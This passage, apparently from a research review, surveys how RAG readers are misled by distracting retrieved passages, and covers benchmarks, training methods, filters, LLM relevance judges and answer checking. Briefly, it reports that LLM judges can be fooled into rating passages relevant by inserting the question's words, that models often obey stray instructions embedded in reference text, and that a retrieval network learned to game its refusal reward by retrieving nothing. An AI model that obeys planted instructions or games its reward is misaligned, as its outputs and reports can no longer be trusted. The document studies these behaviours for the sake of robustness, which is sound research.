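Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave eleven models from five families ordinary search results for 1,500 questions. They varied the number of Wikipedia passages from 5 to 100 and put them in three different orders. They then calculated three scores:

- The no-degradation rate is how often an answer with retrieval is at least as good as the model's answer without it.
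- Size robustness is how often an answer with more passages is at least as good as every answer with fewer.
- Order robustness measures how little the answers change when the same passages come in a different order.

Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored above 90%. These results are more encouraging than those from tests with specially written distractors. Larger models usually answered more questions correctly but weren't consistently more robust. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was more robust overall than the 70B version.

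This comparison is unfair to larger models, as Cao and colleagues partly explain. A model that can answer more questions unaided has more right answers to lose, and one that can answer none gets a perfect no-degradation rate. Suppose retrieval spoils two models' right answers to 10% of all questions. A model that could answer 70% of the questions unaided loses a seventh of its right answers, while one that could answer only 30% loses a third. The first model has resisted the passages much better, but both have the same no-degradation rate.

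The losses still matter to users. Without retrieval, Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, did better than o3-mini, but retrieval lowered its performance and put it behind o3-mini. It did worse with retrieval than without it on about 14% of questions.

More recently, *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) added true statements about the wrong date, place or person to multiple-choice questions. For example, a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 might come with a statement of the 2016 wage. The results included only questions that the model had answered correctly without any added text.

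| Reader | Misled by the statement alone | Misled with the right statement also present |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.6% | 0.8% |

The largest of these models was misled most often. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers used a compressed version of the 32B model. That model could also answer more of the questions, so its set of questions probably included facts that it had learned less firmly. But the results give no sign that quadrupling a model's size solves the problem, while adding the right statement nearly solved it for all three models.

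The results for namesakes are much worse. For questions from AmbigDocs, the added statement was about someone or something else with the same name. With only that statement in the prompt, the six models that Wang and colleagues tested switched to the namesake's answer 74% of the time on average. When the statement was about a different place, the lowest rate was 8%. The questions came from different sources, so wording and content may account for part of this gap. Still, the models could answer these questions unaided, and every statement made clear whom or what it was about.

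Wang and colleagues also asked the models separately whether each statement applied to the question. The models correctly answered no for only 62% of the misleading statements. Even after correctly answering no, they chose the wrong answer to the question itself 20% of the time. All six models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. A model that reasons could check whether the statement applies and then use the result.

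### Reasoning models can still fail

The benchmark NoisyBench, from *Lost in the Noise*, tests whether reasoning models do better in practice. Three of its eleven tests concern retrieval. SealQA has questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results, while MultihopRAG and MuSiQue have questions that require combining several facts. The table shows scores with no distractors and with hard distractors.

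| Reader | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 64.0% | 84.0% → 33.0% | 87.3% → 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% → 59.2% | 77.0% → 31.0% | 82.0% → 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4% → 41.4% | 70.0% → 63.3% | 80.0% → 67.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4% → 37.6% | 77.0% → 72.4% | 85.0% → 64.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 54.4% → 41.5% | 65.0% → 28.0% | 75.0% → 22.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.8% → 31.7% | 75.8% → 29.0% | 70.0% → 16.2% |

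Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51 points on MultihopRAG but less than 2 on SealQA, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost about 5 points on MultihopRAG and 23 on SealQA. A model's result on one set of distractors is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another. Input length alone doesn't explain Gemini's loss on MultihopRAG, because random documents lowered its score only to 81.0%.

NoisyBench's retrieval tests use hard distractors from the original datasets, which makes them more realistic than most of its other tests, where a language model wrote the hard distractors. The exact losses are less certain, because the paper gives conflicting results for Qwen3 30B. It first reports a score of 28.0% on MultihopRAG with hard distractors, but a later table gives 61.0% for the same model before any extra training, which would make the loss 4 points rather than 37. The error may affect only this model, but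 the other large losses need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

The researchers also compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally resisted distractors better, but most of the gain came between the 4B and 8B models, and the 14B and 32B models did almost equally well.

Giving the models tools didn't solve the problem either. The researchers turned them into agents with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. Without distractors, the agents did better than the plain models, but with distractors they did worse. The paper attributes the worse results to errors that carry over from one step to the next. An agent that accepts a misleading passage may base its next search on it and retrieve more misleading passages.

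### Does longer reasoning cause the errors?

In NoisyBench, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy when the prompt contained hard distractors. NoisyBench had models answer each question five times, sorted the five answers by length and compared the accuracy of the shortest answers with that of longer ones. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate for every model and test examined. Every question contributed to each length group, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result. Without distractors, longer reasoning helped on MuSiQue.

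The comparison still doesn't prove that length causes errors. A model might accept a misleading passage early and then write at length while trying to reconcile it with the other evidence. In that case, the answer would still be wrong if the model stopped sooner. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign the amount of reasoning at random instead of sorting answers by the length the model produced.

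Distracting text doesn't always make reasoning longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote considerably less reasoning when a problem came with long, irrelevant text than when they saw the problem alone. This is compatible with NoisyBench, which found longer reasoning when distractors resembled the question. Models may reason less about text that is plainly irrelevant and more about text that might matter.

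*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy by about as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode. The reported statistics imply a p-value of about 0.67 for the difference between the two drops, so there is no sign that reasoning helped, though the study could have missed a modest effect. A developer choosing between the two kinds of model would still get fewer wrong answers from those that reason, because they are more accurate without the passage.

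*TRIO* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Search-R1, a system that reasons between searches. The researchers replaced one or three of the top five passages with passages ranked around 1,000th, and Search-R1 was more sensitive to this than other methods. But each replacement may have removed a gold passage, so some of the drop in performance probably came from missing evidence. With images, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models with reasoning training generally mentioned distracting details more often than the models they were built from.

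There is also evidence that reasoning helps, at least in large models. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. Without reasoning, larger Qwen3 models did worse, perhaps because they are better at following instructions of any kind. The pass rate was 66% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 38% for the one with 235 billion. Reasoning improved the results of each of the three largest models. A stray instruction is different from a misleading fact, but both require the model to decide which parts of the text to use.

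### The strongest models in late 2026

Recent models usually handle distractors well when the right document is in the prompt. Their losses in the MUDDLE tests were small. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) found no steady decline as the number of distractors rose. Accuracy was 62.5% with five distractors and 57.8% with twenty, and the position of the gold passage made no clear difference. These percentages could come from as few as 64 questions, in which case the drop would be three questions.

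Poor search results are a much bigger problem. The same paper gave two models questions about fast-changing facts and let them use one of three search tools.

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |

Without search, GPT-5.4 scored 48.6%, so two of the three search tools lowered its score. The much smaller Qwen model improved with all three, probably because it had fewer right answers to lose. GPT-5.4 beat Qwen by almost 28 points with OpenAI's own tool but by less than 1 point with Tavily, so the stronger model's advantage depended heavily on the quality of the search results. The scores don't separate the effects of misleading passages, missing evidence and unnecessary abstention, so hard distractors may account for only part of the drop.

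Larger models also don't always do better when search results conflict. A 9-billion-parameter search agent described in *Glasseek* (2026) scored only 50.0% on Seal-0, the hardest part of SealQA, but still beat GPT-5.2, a far more general model. Its developers had trained it to plan searches and check evidence, which evidently mattered more than size on this test.

These tests don't include the most capable models released since the summer. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check the questions for MisleadQA but didn't test either model on them. Such models probably make fewer of these mistakes than the older ones in this section, but how many fewer is unknown. Newer models also don't always abstain more often when they lack an answer. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions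 without documents, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. If it behaves the same way with retrieved text, it will answer more often than Mythos 5 when the search returns only a hard distractor.

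## Can the reader learn to resist, or must misleading passages be kept out?

Researchers who think the problem lies in the reader try to train it to ignore passages that don't answer the question, while those who think it lies in the retriever try to remove such passages before they reach the reader. The choice is partly practical, because a developer who rents a commercial model often can't retrain it but can always change what goes into the prompt.

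### Training on irrelevant passages

In 2023, training rarely included retrieved passages, so language models had little chance to learn when to ignore them. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Llama 2 13B was asked who plays Jason on the American soap opera *General Hospital*. Without a search, the model correctly answered Steve Burton. With a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing the character Cooper Barrett, it answered incorrectly.

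To correct this, the researchers took 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches that many of the earlier experiments used. They put one passage before each question and trained the model to give the right answer whatever the passage said. The passage was equally likely to be Google's top result, a result ranked about ninth, or the top result for another question. Training took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The table compares this mixture with two other ways of training on the same questions.

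| Passages in training | Tested with top result | Tested with low-ranked result | Tested with random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 37.0% | 31.1% |
| Top results only | 46.3% | 38.2% | 31.4% |
| Mixture | 45.7% | 37.9% | 33.8% |

A model trained and tested without passages scored 34.1%, so a random passage did almost no harm to the model trained on the mixture. The low-ranked results are more like hard distractors, and with those, training on the mixture did no better than training on top results alone. Across three question sets, training on the mixture had an average advantage over training on top results of 3.2 points with random passages and 0.4 with low-ranked ones.

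Low-ranked results and random passages also cause different errors. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of cases from Natural Questions in which the model answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. The wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the cases with low-ranked results and 37% of those with random passages. A model that has learned to ignore unrelated text may therefore still copy a plausible name from text on the right subject.

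### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues trained on harder material, using 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages each. One training set used the top five search results, and another used the top five after reranking. For the third, they chose the passages with the highest distracting effect from those they had retrieved or generated with a language model. Half of the examples in this set included one relevant passage, and the rest had none. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on other questions from the same collection.

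| Training passages | No passage has the answer | A passage has the answer | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Search results | 21.0% | 62.4% | 46.9% |
| Reranked results | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Most distracting | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

Training on the most distracting passages instead of search results raised accuracy by 11.0 points when the retrieved text lacked the answer and lowered it by 2.6 points when the answer was there. At those rates, the method improves overall accuracy only if the search misses the answer for more than about a fifth of questions. In this test, the search missed it for about 37%. The method would help less with a better retriever. On PopQA, a set of questions about less famous subjects, it scored slightly below training on reranked results, though the difference was not statistically significant.

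When no passage has the answer, the model can only be right by using what it learned earlier. The training examples always gave the true answer as the target, even when all five passages were misleading, so they taught the model to fall back on its memory. This helps with a question like Lincoln's birthday, but the model has no memory of the date an employee joined a firm, and the training has given it practice at answering when it should abstain.

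One could instead train the reader to abstain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, replaced some answers in their training data with "I don't know". The trained models often gave more right answers than before, but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In some versions, Mistral abstained more but gave fewer right answers.

### Rewarding the model for finding useful text

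In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. *Lost in the Noise* points out that a model can earn this reward by answering from memory, without separating useful text from distractors. The researchers therefore added a reward for the reasoning. The model has to write the helpful information between two markers, either copied or paraphrased, and a second model compares it with the passage known to be helpful. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

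The next table averages the scores on NoisyBench's three retrieval tests, all with hard distractors. The Llama model is a version that DeepSeek trained to reason. The starting score for Qwen3 30B uses the higher of the two conflicting figures in the paper.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 18.4% | 48.3% |
| Prompting | 27.7% | 17.1% | 52.8% |
| Supervised training | 18.4% | 16.5% | 30.4% |
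| Reward for the answer | 27.4% | 36.1% | 51.4% |
| Rewards for the answer and for finding useful text | 29.7% | 32.7% | 53.2% |

The paper concludes that the added reward consistently beats a reward for the answer alone. That holds for the average of all eleven tests, most of which don't involve retrieval. On the three retrieval tests, the added reward raised both Qwen models' scores by about two points, but Llama scored lower with it on every test. For the largest model, a prompt designed for finding facts in long documents did better than the reward for the answer alone. It came within half a point of the two rewards together and took far less computation.

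Supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers, made all three models worse. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, where new training erases older abilities. Yoran et al. and Amiraz et al. both got good results from supervised training, probably because they trained and tested on similar short questions. The models here were reasoning models, which had more abilities to lose, and most of their training examples called for longer answers.

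Without distractors, Qwen3 4B averages 66% on these tests and Llama 56%. Distractors lower both scores, and even the best result in the table recovers less than a tenth of Qwen3 4B's loss and a little under half of Llama's. The reward also requires training examples in which somebody has marked the helpful text.

### Why a filter that scores resemblance keeps the wrong passages

The simplest filter drops every passage whose similarity to the question falls below a cut-off. In the Lincoln example, BM25 gives the Robert passage a score of 6.4 and the Kentucky passage 0, so any cut-off that removes the misleading passage also removes the right one.

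Resemblance filters remove a lot of useless text, but most of it was harmless. Suppose a search returns twenty passages: the gold passage, four hard distractors and fifteen weak ones. If the filter keeps the five most similar, the reader gets the gold passage and all four hard distractors, whose share of the passages rises from 20% to 80%. Adding a reranker doesn't solve this, because the irrelevant passages it ranks highly also tend to be distracting. Shortening the prompt still helps when the text is very long, as Gao and colleagues found, but it leaves the most misleading passages in place.

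In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) tested whether a system should keep fewer passages. They trained a small model to predict from the question whether it needed two, three or four passages, and kept that many instead of the usual five. In another version, a language model read the candidate passages and chose that many of them. The table shows exact matches with the expected answer, using their best reranker.

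| Question set | Top five | Predicted number, by rank | Predicted number, chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 17.7% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 48.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| MultihopRAG | 60.1% | 61.9% | 62.5% |

Keeping fewer passages by rank lowered accuracy on MuSiQue and made almost no difference on 2WikiMultihopQA. With an embedding search, accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 14.1% to 12.8% even when the researchers supplied the true number of passages to keep instead of a predicted one, because some of the needed passages ranked too low to be kept. Scores rose on all three datasets when a model read the passages before choosing which to keep. The reader, Flan-T5-XL, is an old model, so the differences matter more here than the scores.

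### Testing passages against a drafted answer

A filter can also check whether a passage supports a particular answer. Yoran and colleagues had the reader answer each question twice, with and without the retrieved passage. A small entailment model then estimated the probability that the question and the passage-based answer, taken together, followed from the passage. If the probability was at least 0.5, the system kept that answer. Otherwise it used the answer written without the passage.

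| Question set | No passage | Top result | Top result with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 |

The last two sets contain questions that web pages seldom answer directly, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. Retrieval slightly lowered the scores on both, and the filter prevented the loss. When the passages were random, the filter restored all five scores to their levels without retrieval. But it also removed two thirds of the benefit of retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA, where an answer usually takes several steps.

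The researchers examined up to 25 cases per question set in which retrieval had helped but the entailment model had given a low probability of entailment. In about half of them, the passage supported the answer and the entailment model was wrong. In many of the others, the passage alone didn't support the answer, and the reader had answered correctly by combining the passage with information it had already learned.

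McCoy and colleagues found that older models tested on entailment accept one sentence as following from another because it repeats the other's words, so an entailment filter may share some of the weakness it is supposed to correct. A filter that works properly rejects "1843" as an answer drawn from the Robert passage. It doesn't solve the problem of namesakes, because a passage saying that Anna Mae's will close on 31 July does support that date as an answer to "When is Anna Mae's closing?" When the filter rejects a passage, the system again relies on the reader's memory.

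Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, developed this idea into a way to choose, for each question, whether to use retrieval. One of their measures is how much better the passages support the answer written with them than the answer written without them. A trained predictor that uses the question, the passages and the answers worked better. Choosing for each question gave better answers overall than always using retrieval, which made the answers to more than 30% of one set of questions worse. Measures based only on the question and the collection could not predict the benefit, so the system has to run the search before it can decide whether to use the results.

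Writing two answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Dado and colleagues also trained a predictor on the reader's internal state before it starts to answer. This predictor used less compute and came much closer to the accuracy of the methods that need a finished answer.

### Asking whether the passages are enough

An alternative is to check, before looking at any answer, whether the passages contain enough information. Joren and colleagues call the context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. In one of their examples, the statement that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to determine where Bob was born. Similarly, the birth date of Lincoln's son isn't sufficient to determine when Lincoln was born.

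The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a live system can use it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the passages contained the known correct answer matched the labels on only 81%, because the words of the answer can appear in a passage that doesn't answer the question.

Such a test is useful because the mere presence of passages seems to make readers more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable because the passages sometimes contained the answer, but all the models often answered incorrectly when the context was insufficient.

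Abstaining whenever the test fails would be too strict, because leading models were still right in 35% to 62% of those cases. Some of these questions allowed only two answers, and for others the model supplied a missing fact from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer was right. The system abstains when the combined score falls below a threshold, which the developer can set higher for medical questions than for creative ones. The largest gain was for Gemma 2 27B on one question set, where the share of given answers that were right rose by more than 10%. On another set, the combined score did no better for that model than its own estimate alone.

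Sufficiency doesn't guarantee that the passages are about the right person. The definition deliberately allows a passage to support a wrong answer, and Joren and colleagues mention two people with the same name, where the passages describe one and the expected answer concerns the other. A report about the Illinois bakery would count as sufficient. So would context for "What sport does Mia play?" that described a Mia in New York who plays basketball and another in California who plays volleyball. The reader would have the information to tell them apart, but could still merge them and answer that Mia plays both.

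### Letting the reader's results guide the search

Most filters judge passages one at a time, although passages can mislead a reader in combination. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* describes a retriever that learns from how the reader answers when given the whole set of selected passages. A small network receives the similarity scores of all the passages, but not their text. It chooses an upper and a lower limit, and the reader gets every passage whose score falls between them. If the answer is right, training makes that choice of limits more likely. The researchers also tried letting the network pick passages individually, but it gradually came to select almost all of them.

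The table gives average scores for five open readers and four commercial ones on documents of up to 128,000 tokens. In the refusal task, the document never contains the answer, so the reader should decline to answer.

| Text given to the reader | Finding a fact: open | Finding a fact: commercial | Refusing: open | Refusing: commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages, reranked | 71.6 | 75.2 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
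| Whole document | 56.2 | 88.0 | 49.5 | 58.4 |
| Learned range | 77.3 | 90.5 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The learned range gave the best results for finding facts, using only 21% of the document for the open readers and half of it for the commercial ones. The network evidently learned to select more text for the stronger readers because they could handle it. On average, versions of the network also beat using five reranked passages on two question sets from another benchmark.

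On the refusal task, the network did worse than ordinary RAG because it supplied more text that looked relevant. The researchers left this task out of training because, when they tried including it, the network learned to make the reader refuse by retrieving nothing or only irrelevant passages. The network also can't tell the father's date from the son's, since it never reads the passages. If the two rank close together, it will usually take both or neither.

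### Judges that respond to the question's own words

Several of these methods rely on a language model to judge passages, and shared words can also influence these judges. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to rate passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The passages that models wrongly rated as relevant contained more of the question's words than those they correctly rejected.

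To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers made passages of 100 random words and inserted the question at a random point in each. GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages as perfectly relevant with a basic prompt, and made fewer such errors with more detailed prompts. When the researchers inserted the question into real but irrelevant passages, GPT-4 more often gave a rating above 0, though usually only 1. GPT-4o made far fewer errors, particularly with random words.

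A good average score can hide this weakness. The basic prompt produced ratings that agreed well with human assessors' ratings, but it was among the easiest to fool. Alaofi and colleagues note that word matches also influence human assessors. The effect varies between models. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that inserting the question or its key words had little or no effect on two model judges, although inserting other sentences did fool them.

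Small models are attractive for filtering because they are cheap to run. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters judged whether passages were relevant. Measured against human assessors' judgments, the models wrongly accepted 19% to 45% of all passages and wrongly rejected only 2% to 11%, depending on the model and the test set. Their average confidence was above 95% whether they were right or wrong, so a developer can't catch the errors by discarding uncertain judgments. The researchers also inserted sentences that used the question's words without answering it, such as one that mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words grouped together. They conclude that surface cues like these can strongly affect the ratings.

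The models did better when they compared two passages. Yu and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders. In 24% to 45% of pairs, the choice changed with the order, but when it stayed the same, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. A filter could therefore act only on consistent choices, though it would have to run each comparison twice. But comparisons only rank passages against each other, so if the gold passage is missing, the filter would still pick the best distractor.

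These judges are small or date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are probably less easily misled by stray words. A statement about the wrong person or date is a harder test, and the models Wang and colleagues tested often failed it.

### Checking the finished answer

A finished answer is easier to check than a list of passages because it makes a definite claim. The checks that most directly address the errors this report describes are whether each cited passage is about the person or thing in the question and whether it states the claim. Both work best if the system first writes the claim as a complete sentence, such as "Abraham Lincoln was born on 1 August 1843", because "1843" alone doesn't show whose birth it is. The table applies both checks to the Lincoln example, along with two cruder ones that only match words.

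| Check | "1843", citing the Robert passage | "1809", citing the Kentucky passage |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage contain Abraham Lincoln's name? | Yes | No |
| Does it contain the date? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the person born on that date Abraham Lincoln? | No, it is his son | Yes, if the checker knows that he was the sixteenth president |
| Does it state the whole claim? | No | Yes, on the same condition |

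A checker that matched names and dates would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one, just as BM25 ranked the wrong passage first. The Robert passage mentions Abraham Lincoln, so the checker has to determine whose date the passage gives. It can accept the Kentucky passage only if it can work out who the sixteenth president was. Keeping the source document's title with the passage would make it easy to identify him, and may be the only way to identify an obscure person.

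The complete claim about the Ontario bakery is that Anna Mae's in Millbank is closing on 31 July, and a passage about Illinois doesn't state that. If the answer left out Millbank, only the check on the business could catch the error. If the passage no longer mentioned Illinois, the checker would have to go back to the original page.

Checking each sentence separately doesn't catch a merged answer, such as the biography that combined two Senator Grundys. The checker also has to verify that all the cited passages concern the same person. If they don't, the system can list the people separately or ask which one the user means.

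The entailment filter that Yoran and colleagues tested is close to a check on the claim, and it suggests that such a check would probably reject some right answers. Suppose a reader gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Users then see 760 answers, of which 5% are wrong instead of 20%, but the system withholds 80 right answers. If the checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers because it is misled by the same passages as the reader, 14% of the answers that users see are wrong. Using a second model as the checker doesn't guarantee independent errors, since the same passages tend to distract different readers.

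A failed check also doesn't supply the right answer. If the search returned only the Robert passage, the system can search again, perhaps with "sixteenth president" in the query, and abstain if it still finds nothing.
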